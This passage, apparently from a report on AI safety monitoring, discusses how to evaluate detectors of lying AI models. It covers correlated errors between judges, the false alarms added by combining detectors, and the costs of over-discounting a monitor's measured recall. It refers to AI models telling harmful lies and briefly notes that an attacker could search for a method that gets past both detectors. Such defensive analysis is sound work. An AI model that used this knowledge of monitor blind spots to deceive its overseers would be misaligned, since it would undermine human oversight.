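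Judges from different companies can still miss the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring how much the judges' errors correlate, and repeating this after every model update. For detectors, this means running both on the same known cases and counting those that both miss. If they jointly miss none of 100 cases, the true joint miss rate could still be 3%, so supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 cases with no joint misses. Until someone has run this test, a safety argument that depends on the detectors should assume that the second one adds nothing. An attacker can also look for a method that gets past both, and finding one would make the misses overlap much more than in an ordinary test.

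Detectors that work in different ways are more likely to complement each other. EleutherAI used its probe only on transcripts in which the suspect model had called tools and the judge found no factual claims to check, since a judge that relies on checking facts has little evidence in these cases. Using the probe this way, together with a second signal from the suspect model's internals, raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945.

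Combining detectors can also add false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless transcripts can together flag up to 2%. If reviewers can handle only 1%, both thresholds have to rise, and each detector will then miss more than it did alone. A fair test would compare the pair with the better single detector at the same total false positive rate. If the pair does better, it's worth using in a supporting role even when the two detectors' misses are highly correlated.

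### The cost of discounting too much

A larger discount can make a decision less safe, because the alternative to a weak monitor is often no monitor, which has a recall of zero. In the worked example, a company that assumed the probe had no skill would have turned down about \$80,000 in savings per 100,000 transcripts and missed 18 harmful lies.

In *Aletheia's Quest*, a simple prompted judge kept only 12% of its AUROC skill on the harder data. Someone who applied that figure to all prompted judges would have given up on them. But EleutherAI raised AUROC on the same data from 0.556 to 0.885 by splitting the judge's task into steps, while still using the small judge that the contest allowed. EleutherAI writes that text-only monitoring went much further than it had expected.

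Even a small change to the prompt can affect a detector's result. Hopkins and colleagues found that models of all sizes detected lies better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. So a poor result for one version of a cheap monitor is weak evidence against the whole approach, and trying another prompt takes little effort.

A reviewer can also be more cautious than intended by choosing a pessimistic value for every uncertain quantity. If five unrelated quantities each have only a 10% chance of being as bad as assumed or worse, the chance that all five are that bad is one in 100,000. The result looks like a careful estimate but is close to a worst-case bound. It's better to use realistic values throughout, then apply one margin at the end that matches the stakes.

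Companies that discount a new monitor's published recall but take their current monitor's recall at face value give the current one an unfair advantage. Berman and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates can lead managers to reject a change that would have helped. They also show that correcting for selection makes an estimate noisier, sometimes so noisy that nobody can tell whether the new option beats the old. For a cheap monitor in a supporting role, a short trial of both will usually show which is better sooner than refining the correction would.

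If a detector's results are discounted as heavily after an independent rebuild as before it, its makers have little reason to pay for one. This is a good argument for reducing the discount as verified evidence comes in.

Discounting a monitor's recall is also no reason to ignore its flags. At a base rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor that catches only 18% of lies has lower precision than one that catches 96%, but two-thirds of its flags are still correct. A company that dismissed those flags because the monitor had done poorly in a re-test would miss lies that the monitor had already caught.

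A heavy discount is most justified when a decision is hard to reverse and depends on the detector raising no flags, as when a company publishes a model's weights. Discounting too much might delay a safe release by some months, but discounting too little could lead to the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall. For a monitor that a company can switch off the next day, a mistake in either direction does little harm, and the company will learn more by running the monitor than by debating the size of the discount.
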